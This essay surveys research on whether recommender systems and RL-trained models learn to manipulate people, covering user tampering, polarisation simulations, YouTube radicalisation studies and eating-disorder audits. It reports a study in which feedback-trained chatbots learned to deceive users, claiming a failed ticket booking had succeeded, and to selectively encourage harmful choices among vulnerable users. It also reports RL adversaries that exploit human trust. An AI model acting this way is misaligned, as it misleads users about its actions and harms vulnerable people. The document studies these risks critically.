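In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. The presence of an incentive to change people depends on the people themselves, but whether training reveals it depends largely on the system's horizon and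 data.

Reward horizons vary widely. Yahoo's news bandit counted only the click, while YouTube's REINFORCE generator counted rewards for 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation could earn credit for putting someone in the mood to keep watching. If a series of recommendations drew that person into conspiracy theories over three months, each one could earn credit only for the extra viewing it brought on the same day.

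Recommendations certainly change people a little. Someone who has just watched an hour of knitting videos knows more about knitting and may be tired of it. The argument holds only if the changes are large and lasting enough to affect later rewards.

The argument also depends on some of those changes raising the reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons they might. There may be more content to suit some tastes than others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. But viewers who become bored, annoyed or ashamed of their habits may watch less. This premise is especially hard for outsiders to check, because only the platform knows how much people watch after their tastes change.

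Even a change that raises the reward can be hard to discover. Suppose it takes five sessions of bait in a row to hook someone, and the app tries bait at random in 5% of sessions. About one viewer in 3.2 million will get bait in all five sessions, so a small app might never come across a case. An app with 400 million viewers would have about 125 cases, which would still be hard to detect among all the other reasons people watch more. Learning is much easier if each session of bait slightly increases viewing in the next, because training can then learn the sequence one session at a time.

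However, the system does not need a record of what the person wants. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The system's state does not include the students' interests, but its recommendations can still change those interests and so affect later clicks.

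Kasirzadeh and Evans call this danger *user tampering*. Their test for it compares the policy that training produced with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what people later wanted. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained policy exploits user tampering.

The app that serves bait meets this definition, because if bait hooked nobody, it would earn 8 minutes every time and useful videos would earn more. An app that taught people chess would also meet the definition, so meeting it shows that an app influences people, but not whether the influence is harmful. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can recruit viewers who are incapable of change.

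### Tolerance and dependence

With repeated opioid use, the same dose relieves less pain (*tolerance*), and the body adapts so that stopping brings on withdrawal (*dependence*). Whether a program would have an incentive to cause these changes depends on its reward.

Suppose a program's weekly reward is 10 minus the patient's average pain score. Opioids give a reward of 7 in the first week, but tolerance cuts that to 5 in every later week. Other painkillers give a steady 6. These figures are invented and ignore healing. A program that counts only the present week chooses opioids. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 a week, opioids are worth 7 + 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 = 52 and other painkillers are worth 6 / 0.1 = 60, so the program chooses other painkillers. It does so whenever γ is above 1/2. In this case a longer horizon protects the patient, because tolerance lowers the program's later rewards.

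Now suppose the reward is the relief from each dose, measured as pain before the dose minus pain after it. A designer might prefer this because it seems to isolate the drug's effect. A patient who isn't dependent goes from 5 to 3, for a reward of 2. A dependent patient is in withdrawal by the time the next dose is due and goes from 8 to 5, for a reward of 3. The program gets more reward from the dependent patient, who is in more pain both before and after the dose, and a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to make patients dependent. A reward for satisfaction could work the same way if dependent patients were especially grateful for each refill.

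Persistent opioid use would count against a program only if the program had a long horizon. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.9, a harm that appears after 90 days has less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight, compared with about 40% when γ is 0.99.

All of this is theoretical. PowerED doesn't plan beyond the current session, and none of the opioid studies described earlier tested whether a program would learn to make patients dependent.

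### Simulated recommenders that learn to shift people

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would learn user tampering. The recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns a reward of 1 for each click. A user on the strong left starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

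Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see a post from the other side, they become more likely, on average, to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Bail and colleagues, whose 2018 study found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones.

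The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning on five users, ranging from the strong left to the strong right. With partisan users, the policy it learned had three stages:

- In roughly the first quarter, it tried out posts to discover which side the user was on.
- In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked.
- In the second half, it mostly showed posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often.

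By rough arithmetic, this gains more clicks than it loses. Showing the strong left-wing user eight right-wing posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If that raises the chance of a click on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%, the last 15 posts gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks. The recommender used the same tactics on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on the centrist, whose interests the posts could not change.

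The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find this strategy when it exists. It provides no evidence that the strategy exists on YouTube, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users. A simpler recommender, which chose posts at random for the first third and then used whichever source had done best, earned about as much reward. It wasn't completely harmless, since its random posts would have polarised some users by accident. Still, the trained policy seems to have gained little from its more elaborate strategy, even though training repeatedly produced it.

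Carroll and colleagues studied changes in taste more generally, using simulated users who start with similar tastes and gradually adopt ones they expect the feed to serve better. This assumption comes from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers compared an RL recommender with a *myopic* one, which counts only the present reward.

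They then scored the items that users chose against three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic recommender | RL recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The tastes the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The RL recommender was clearly better by the usual measure, engagement at the time. But it had drawn users towards one region of taste, and its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

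Users' original tastes are a debatable standard, since someone who comes to love opera also departs from them. Carroll and colleagues accept this and say they wouldn't want a system to keep people's preferences from changing. They used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a recommender, and the RL system did even worse by that measure. They also tested a penalty for such shifts in taste, one of several training methods meant to weaken the incentive to cause them.

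Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which RL would act on its incentive to change people, and that some real settings may differ. In 2022 they noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) examined deliberate misuse by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage them to shift users' political beliefs. Whoever sets such a reward has chosen the manipulation, so it isn't a hidden side effect of engagement. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

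### Are bandits safe because they don't plan?

A contextual bandit maximizes only the immediate reward, so the argument above seems not to apply to it. If its state records whether each viewer is hooked, it will show bait to hooked viewers because that yields 14 minutes of watch time, but it will never give up two minutes of watch time to hook someone new.

The problem arises when the state leaves this out. Suppose the app tends to show each viewer the same kind of video for ten sessions in a row. Useful videos average 10 minutes a session, while bait averages (8 + 9 × 14) / 10 = 13.4 minutes. The bandit will rate bait higher and serve more of it, even though it does not plan ahead.

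Mixing bait and useful videos at random helps only if bait is rare. Suppose one useful session is enough to unhook someone, so that bait gets 14 minutes after bait but 8 after a useful video. If bait makes up 5% of sessions, it averages 8.3 minutes, less than useful videos do. If it makes up more than a third, it averages more than 10 minutes and does better than useful videos. A bandit would therefore tend to keep showing whichever kind it began with.

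Krueger and colleagues observed something like this in a much simpler test. In each round, a learner can take an extra half-point now, or give it up and receive one point more in the next round. Always giving it up averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always taking it. The researchers set the discount to 0, so the learner should have ignored future rewards and always taken the half-point. Yet in three runs out of five, a Q-learning program kept giving it up 80–90% of the time, because its earlier choices had skewed its data. After it had been giving up the half-point for a while, each such choice usually followed another, and the extra point from the previous round made giving up seem to earn more.

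Short-sighted learners can also stop behaving as intended when a second process chooses among them. Krueger and colleagues used *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Short-sighted learners trained without this method almost always took the half-point, as intended, but those trained with it often gave up the half-point, because learners that did so scored better and were copied more often.

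The researchers found a similar effect in a toy news recommender. Its simulated users grow more interested in whatever topic it puts at the top, and they use the service more often the more that topic interests them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, until typically only one type remained. A recommender can thus improve its score without changing anyone's interests if the people it predicts badly leave. As in the other simulations, the researchers built the influence on users into the model, so the experiment tests only whether the training method uses it.

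This matters because companies also choose among algorithms. Engineers retrain a model, test several versions on live viewers and keep the one with the best results. Gilbert and colleagues suggest viewing such decisions as "human-driven RL". In a ten-session trial of the hooked-viewer app, each viewer would spend 134 minutes on a version that served bait and 100 on one that served useful videos. The engineers would keep the bait version even if its algorithm were a simple predictor with no horizon, because the length of the trial would in effect become the horizon.

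That is a serious objection to treating bandits and predictors as safe, but how strong it is depends on how companies run their trials. Engineers choose slowly and among a few versions at a time, so they are much less likely than RL to find an elaborate sequence of steps. They can also look at complaints, surveys and other evidence outside the reward. A longer trial may also count against bait, as Facebook's two-year experiment with a lower-quality feed suggests.

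### Steering people in laboratory games

Real people have behaved much as the incentive argument predicts, at least in short games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained RL programs to steer people's choices in three games. For each game, they fitted a neural network to records of how people play, then trained an RL program, the "adversary", against that network because training it on live people would have been too slow. New participants recruited online then played against the adversary.

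In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy or sad face after each choice. The adversary decided in advance which squares would win, and tried to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it couldn't give the target more. Even so, 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time on average. In simulations, the adversary tended to assign wins to the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to notice.

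This depended on a good model of people. The adversary pushed a simulated human player towards the target 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm did so only 58.1% of the time with the same simulated player.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. It received no information about how each person was doing, so it followed a fixed plan based on other people's behaviour rather than adapting in real time. People still made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

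The remaining task, a trust game, most resembles the hooked-viewer example. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary decides how much to pay back. An adversary rewarded for its own profit repaid generously early on, which encouraged people to invest more. It then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It gave up money at first to gain trust that would earn it more later, just as the video app gives up two minutes.

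The researchers used the same method to train another adversary, with a reward that was highest when both sides finished with equal amounts. It too built up people's trust, but used that trust to even out the earnings rather than to exploit them.

The experiments show that RL can find weaknesses in human choice and exploit them in people it wasn't trained on. But the games were brief and the stakes were very small. In the trust game, for example, each unit of money was worth one US cent. The adversaries changed what people chose during a game, but the researchers didn't examine whether the games had a lasting effect on anyone. They also rewarded the adversaries directly for steering people, whereas a recommender would have to learn that steering people increases viewing.

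### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

A chatbot can influence people through what it says as well as what it chooses to show them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train language models on their users' approval. Other language models played all the users. Each round of training made replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely.

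In therapy-style conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and approved of replies that supported the idea. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage it. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

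The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and good advice to almost everyone else. It identified these users by signs in the conversation that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because few test questions resembled messages from the vulnerable group. An average over all users could also miss the harm, because so few users are in that group.

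In the therapy result, the users already wanted approval, and the model gave it to them in a single exchange. The model didn't need to change anyone to do this, so a bandit could learn to do the same.

Another setting comes closer to preference shaping. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the model for advice. They then made their choice and returned to the conversation, in a better mood if they had gone ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. All four premises hold here over just two exchanges. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for every user to enjoy the harmful choice, but argue that a model could learn to identify those who would.

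When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained with one or two. They expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not find this in their experiments.

Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but taught it to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by questioning the weather at their destination.

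The main doubt is whether real users resemble the simulated ones. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT suggests that some do. But ChatGPT flattered users in general, and the episode provides no evidence that it had learned to identify a vulnerable minority.

### How much a conversation can change someone

Later experiments with real people leave little doubt that a chatbot can change opinions when it argues openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity, probably because the AI could supply more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed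 and length.

A short conversation with a chatbot can shift voters' preferences, and some of the shift lasts. In experiments reported in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), such a conversation moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. David Rand, a senior author of the research, says about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI.

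Covert influence during ordinary use had a far smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

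Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the impressive results in studies haven't translated into real-world persuasion.

The eight-week experiment is the best of these tests of slow, hidden influence on real people, and its result should lower confidence that small nudges add up to large changes of opinion. It bears on the premise that a system's actions change people enough to matter, but it doesn't test the rest of the argument, because the researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. An RL system would try many approaches and keep whatever raised its reward. Political views may also be harder to change than viewing habits or, especially, a patient's tolerance to a drug.

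YouTube's recommender also chooses what to suggest every time someone opens the homepage, whereas this chatbot could address the policy only when it came up. Finding out whether those suggestions change viewers requires field studies of YouTube itself.

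## What video recommendation has been shown to do to viewers

YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of the time people spend watching, but that figure may include viewing that would have happened without them. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. In a simple count of clicks, the visit to the hat's page is attributed to the recommender, but someone shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier counts of this kind attributed 10–30% of site activity to recommenders, and the true effect was probably smaller, possibly much smaller.

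Political videos are harder to study than hats. Someone who watches a lot of extreme politics may have found it through the recommender, may have come looking for it, or may have come looking for it because of what the recommender showed them last year. Researchers have used five main methods to tell these apart:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Software watches videos by a fixed rule and logs what the platform suggests | No person makes the choices, and nobody's views can change |
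| Browsing records | Volunteers let researchers log the pages they visit | The log usually shows what people clicked, not what the platform offered |
| Donated data | Users report or share their own recommendations | Volunteers may be unusual, and there is seldom a comparison group |
| Counterfactual bots | Several copies of a real viewer's account continue by different rules | The method takes the viewer's tastes as given |
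| Randomised trials | Researchers change the recommendations for a random group | Most are short, and both groups share one catalogue of videos |

### The argument over radicalisation on YouTube

By 2018, critics were arguing that YouTube led ordinary viewers step by step towards extremism. An influential early audit by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million people who had left comments. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) summarises the audit as finding that people who commented on milder right-wing and contrarian channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that YouTube recommended alt-right channels alongside the milder ones, though not alongside mainstream news. Some people did move towards more extreme channels,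 but we can't tell from their comments whether the recommender caused this.

Other audits reached conflicting conclusions. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev studied about 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos over radical ones. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), which used 100,000 automated accounts, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about right-wing users. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers had their accounts watch. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) object that audits can be based on viewing habits far more extreme than any real person's.

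Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) used reports from 37,380 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Between July 2020 and May 2021, they flagged 3,362 videos that they regretted watching. Research assistants judged that about 12% of the flagged videos either broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't have been recommended under them. Mozilla blamed the algorithm because 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. But if recommendations account for about 70% of viewing, they would draw about 70% of the reports even if recommended videos were no worse than others. Volunteers were also 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This is stronger evidence, though the difference is partly due to people knowing roughly what they are getting when they search for a video. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined and described the reports as subjective impressions.

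Browsing records shifted the debate towards viewers' own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) tracked a large representative sample of Americans across the web. On average, viewing of extreme YouTube videos didn't rise over the months or during a session, and people often reached the videos through links on other sites. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded viewing with a browser extension and found that few people watched extreme channels. Those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to score higher on a measure of hostile sexism. These results make it unlikely that YouTube was radicalising large numbers of people who had no prior interest. But they are correlations, and a recommendation may have first introduced some subscribers to the channel.

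### What the counterfactual bots found

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their bots to avoid this problem. They chose 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was logged between October 2021 and December 2022. Only about 1% of the panel's histories were mostly far-right, so the researchers deliberately over-represented them, choosing 93.

For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos the real person had watched, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

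The three bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Ribeiro, who led the 2020 audit and also worked on this study, said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

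In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. They took longer to fade from the homepage, especially for bots with the longer history.

This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing the typical viewer towards extremes, at least after it changed its recommender in 2019. It is weaker evidence that recommendations play no part in extreme viewing. Suppose 2 of the 15 videos on a homepage are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video 13% of the time, and a viewer who always picks one will watch one 100% of the time. The method attributes the difference of 87 percentage points to the viewer's preference, even if she would never have found those videos without the homepage.

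The method also can't detect whether earlier recommendations had already shaped someone's preferences. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the bots would start from that taste, and the analysis would count it as the person's own.

A small average effect can also hide serious effects on a few viewers. Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do damage across so many users. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, so an effect on one user in a thousand would affect about 247,000 people. It would be hard to detect in a study of a few thousand.

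### When researchers change the recommendations

A randomised trial can show how recommendations affect people who are free to choose among them. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four such trials with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

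In the design Liu and colleagues described in 2023, participants first answered questions about their views. A week later they watched an opening video, chose the next from four suggestions, and continued for up to five videos. Half of those compared, chosen at random, got suggestions that mostly shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The others got an even mix of both sides. Participants then answered questions about the issue, the other party and the news media.

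The slanted suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Guess, one of the researchers, says in Pavlak (2025), in *Research Record*, that the team can rule out even modest short-term effects on opinion. However, people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people.

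Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran a longer study on YouTube itself to see whether a changed watch history would lead it to recommend more news, and whether people would then watch that news. They first tested the change on 8,600 automated accounts trained on the histories of 215 real users. After an account played 20 news videos, the share of news in its recommendations was 2.9 times as high as before.

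They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who had watched enough videos during the study. A browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for one random group. A second group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a third group saw no change. This is what happened to the group with the hidden videos:

| Period | News as a share of recommendations | News as a share of viewing |
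|---|---|---|
| Week 1, before the change | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Weeks 2 and 3, hidden videos playing | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week 4, after the change | 19.0% | 8.7% |

The banners made no measurable difference, and in the group with no change, news stayed at roughly 8% of recommendations and 4% of viewing. Because the researchers chose at random which participants got the new history, the participants' own interests can't explain why YouTube offered them more news. This is the clearest evidence from the real YouTube that recommendations affect what people watch.

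It is much less clear that the extra news changed what people wanted. News's share of viewing was 57% as large as its share of recommendations in week 1, and 46% as large in week 4. People were watching about twice as much news as before because YouTube was recommending more than twice as much, and they were no more inclined to watch the news it recommended. Surveys at the end of week 3 found no effect on political participation, polarisation or the accuracy of people's beliefs.

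Yu and colleagues also found that a rise of one percentage point in the share of news recommended on one day went with a rise of 0.16 points in the share of news watched the next day. A one-point rise in the share watched went with a rise of only 0.02 points in the share recommended the next day. So from one day to the next, recommendations seem to influence viewing more than viewing influences recommendations.

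### A bedtime campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on an unnamed Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days, it gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user after they had received one reminder.

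Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group and 2% of the others received a reminder. The boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall, even though the campaign was meant to get people to bed. Eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the campaign accidentally worked as exploration. The recommender had seldom shown celebrity videos to some people who would have liked them, so it had no data to learn this from. The reminders produced that data, the platform retrained its models on it, and people found it harder to stop watching their feeds. As evidence, the researchers show that the mix of recommendations stayed different after the campaign. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations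 was 3.9% larger in the boosted group than in the other group, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same.

Random assignment leaves little doubt that the campaign backfired, but it doesn't prove that retraining was the reason. Luo and colleagues couldn't observe the retraining directly, so they inferred it from the changed feeds. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share of games, which doesn't fit that explanation neatly. People who started staying up later for any other reason might also see more games, because the feed at 3 a.m. differs from the feed at dinner time.

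The size of the effect is puzzling too. If all the extra use came from the additional people who saw a reminder, a single clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled their night-time use during the campaign. The platform could have tested whether retraining caused the increase by showing the reminders to another group and leaving that group's responses out of the training data. If that group's night-time use had risen as much and for as long, retraining couldn't have been the cause.

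A platform that judged the campaign by how many people saw a reminder would have called it a success. But anyone who adds a well-meant message to a feed that learns from every response also gives it training data, and the feed is still optimised for engagement.

### Compulsive use

None of these figures shows whether people wanted the extra viewing. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a record of time spent doesn't distinguish someone who happily watches for another hour from someone who can't stop.

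*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a randomised experiment on smartphone use that included YouTube among other apps. People who were temporarily paid to use the apps less continued to use them less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Many participants also chose to limit their own future screen time, a sign that they sometimes used the apps more than they wanted to. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

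That is causal evidence of overuse, but the experiment tested the apps as a whole and didn't vary the recommendations, so notifications, messages from friends and endless scrolling could all contribute. Trials that do vary recommendations have mostly measured time spent on the app. Luo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which drastic changes, such as deactivating Facebook or replacing its algorithmic feed with a chronological one, cut use and engagement by roughly 20–50%. Ranking evidently keeps people on an app for longer. It is unknown how much of the added time is compulsive, and this is one of the points disputed in the lawsuits over addictive design.

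### Teenagers and eating-disorder videos

Most tests of what platforms show teenagers use automated or researcher-run accounts, because it would be unethical to assign real 13-year-olds to a feed full of harmful videos. *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, analysed 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to simulated teenage girls. One in three was about eating disorders, and almost two in three were about eating disorders or weight loss. The group then reported 100 harmful videos to YouTube. According to The Independent, YouTube didn't remove, age-restrict or label 81 of them.

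The centre repeated the test in 2026. Its researchers set up an account for a 13-year-old girl, watched ten videos about dieting and body image, and examined the next 100 videos in YouTube's Up Next list. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) reports that one in nine recommendations overall was harmful, down from one in three. For the British account, the figure fell from one in four to one in ten, according to Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), which republished a BBC report. None of the harmful videos carried YouTube's panel directing viewers to support services. YouTube has since removed the videos the centre identified.

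The centre credits regulation for the improvement, since Britain's Online Safety Act began to require protections for children in July 2025. That may be right, but American accounts, which the British law doesn't cover, produced similar results in 2026. Two snapshots aren't enough to tell whether YouTube made one change for every country in response to European and British rules or improved for other reasons.

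The tests show what YouTube offers a new account that has just watched ten videos about dieting. They can't measure how many teenagers watch such a sequence, how many click on what comes next, or how many become ill as a result. The accounts had no other history, so a real teenager with other interests and years of viewing would probably see a more varied list. But a real teenager with an eating disorder would keep clicking, and the tests stop before the recommender can respond to those clicks.

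Other tests used accounts that didn't start with a worrying interest. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2026) used accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 18-year-olds to scroll through YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. When the accounts scrolled YouTube without searching, researchers classed 15% of the videos shown to the younger accounts as harmful, compared with 8% for the older ones. The first harmful video appeared after about three minutes. Most of the harm was of the lowest severity. There were only two accounts for each combination of age, platform and way of browsing, so the gap between the ages could partly be due to chance.

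In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak used far more accounts, 1,000 in each of 18 conditions, to study how YouTube's recommendations change as an account follows them. After about 100 training videos, each account picked a recommended video, got new recommendations and repeated this for 30 rounds. Accounts were more likely to pick videos near the top of the list, regardless of content. The researchers used a text classifier to detect violence and other physical harm, sexual content, and hate.

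Over the 30 rounds, the harmful share of the homepage rose by 2.5 percentage points for accounts that had watched nothing harmful and fell by 1.7 points for accounts whose history was half harmful. YouTube therefore didn't lead all accounts towards worse material. This pattern might occur if the homepage gradually depended less on each account's initial history.

In other conditions, the researchers moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list before the account chose. The rise for innocent accounts then shrank to 0.8 points, and the fall for troubled accounts grew to 3.1 points. The accounts had comparable histories, so this difference comes from what they watched afterwards. This shows the feedback loop operating, though no human viewers were involved.

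TikTok blocked searches for a hashtag associated with extreme thinness in June 2025, after pressure from European regulators. Little (2026) reports in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* that its algorithm still served pro-eating-disorder videos to an account run by Media Matters, another campaign group. A single account can't show how often this happens. Eltaher and colleagues also cite research which found that other teams often couldn't reproduce audits of TikTok, partly because its algorithm changes so fast.

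Surveys gather reports from real people but provide weaker evidence of cause. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, surveyed almost 2,700 patients, professionals and relatives for its *Community Survey Report* (2026). The charity says in *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* that people who spent more time online saw and posted much more about self-harm. It calls this a "dose-response curve", which suggests that time online is the cause. The same curve could also arise if people in a crisis spend more time online and look for others who feel the same way. The respondents chose to take part, so those with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer.

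NEDA also found that time online didn't by itself explain who experienced disordered thoughts and behaviour, and argues that what platforms show people matters more than how long they stay. That fits the audits, but a randomised trial that reduced diet videos in some young volunteers' feeds would test it much better, and would be easier to justify ethically than a trial that added them.

### How creators adapt

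People who make videos also learn from the recommender. *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, a staff handbook from YouTube's most popular creator that leaked in 2024, tells employees to concentrate on three numbers: how many people click on a video, how long they watch, and what percentage they finish. It emphasizes the first minute because so many viewers leave then. YouTube distributes videos according to how viewers respond, and creators study the results, so YouTube doesn't have to instruct anyone to make videos this way.

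The best-known evidence that a change in ranking altered what people publish comes from Facebook. In 2021, Hagey and Horwitz reported in *The Wall Street Journal* on internal research into the company's 2018 ranking change, which favoured posts that drew comments and shares. A political party in Poland told Facebook's researchers that the algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is one party's account of its own behaviour, so it can't show how common the response was, but it includes the party's reason for changing, which browsing data would not.

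Ordinary trials on viewers will miss most of a ranking system's effect on what creators make. If a new system shows angry videos 50% more often and a platform tests it on 1% of viewers, a creator of angry videos gains only about 0.5% more views during the trial, too few to notice. When the platform introduces the system for everyone, the gain becomes 50% and other creators start making angry videos too. The trial can't show how viewers will respond to these new videos, because it only measured their responses to the old catalogue.

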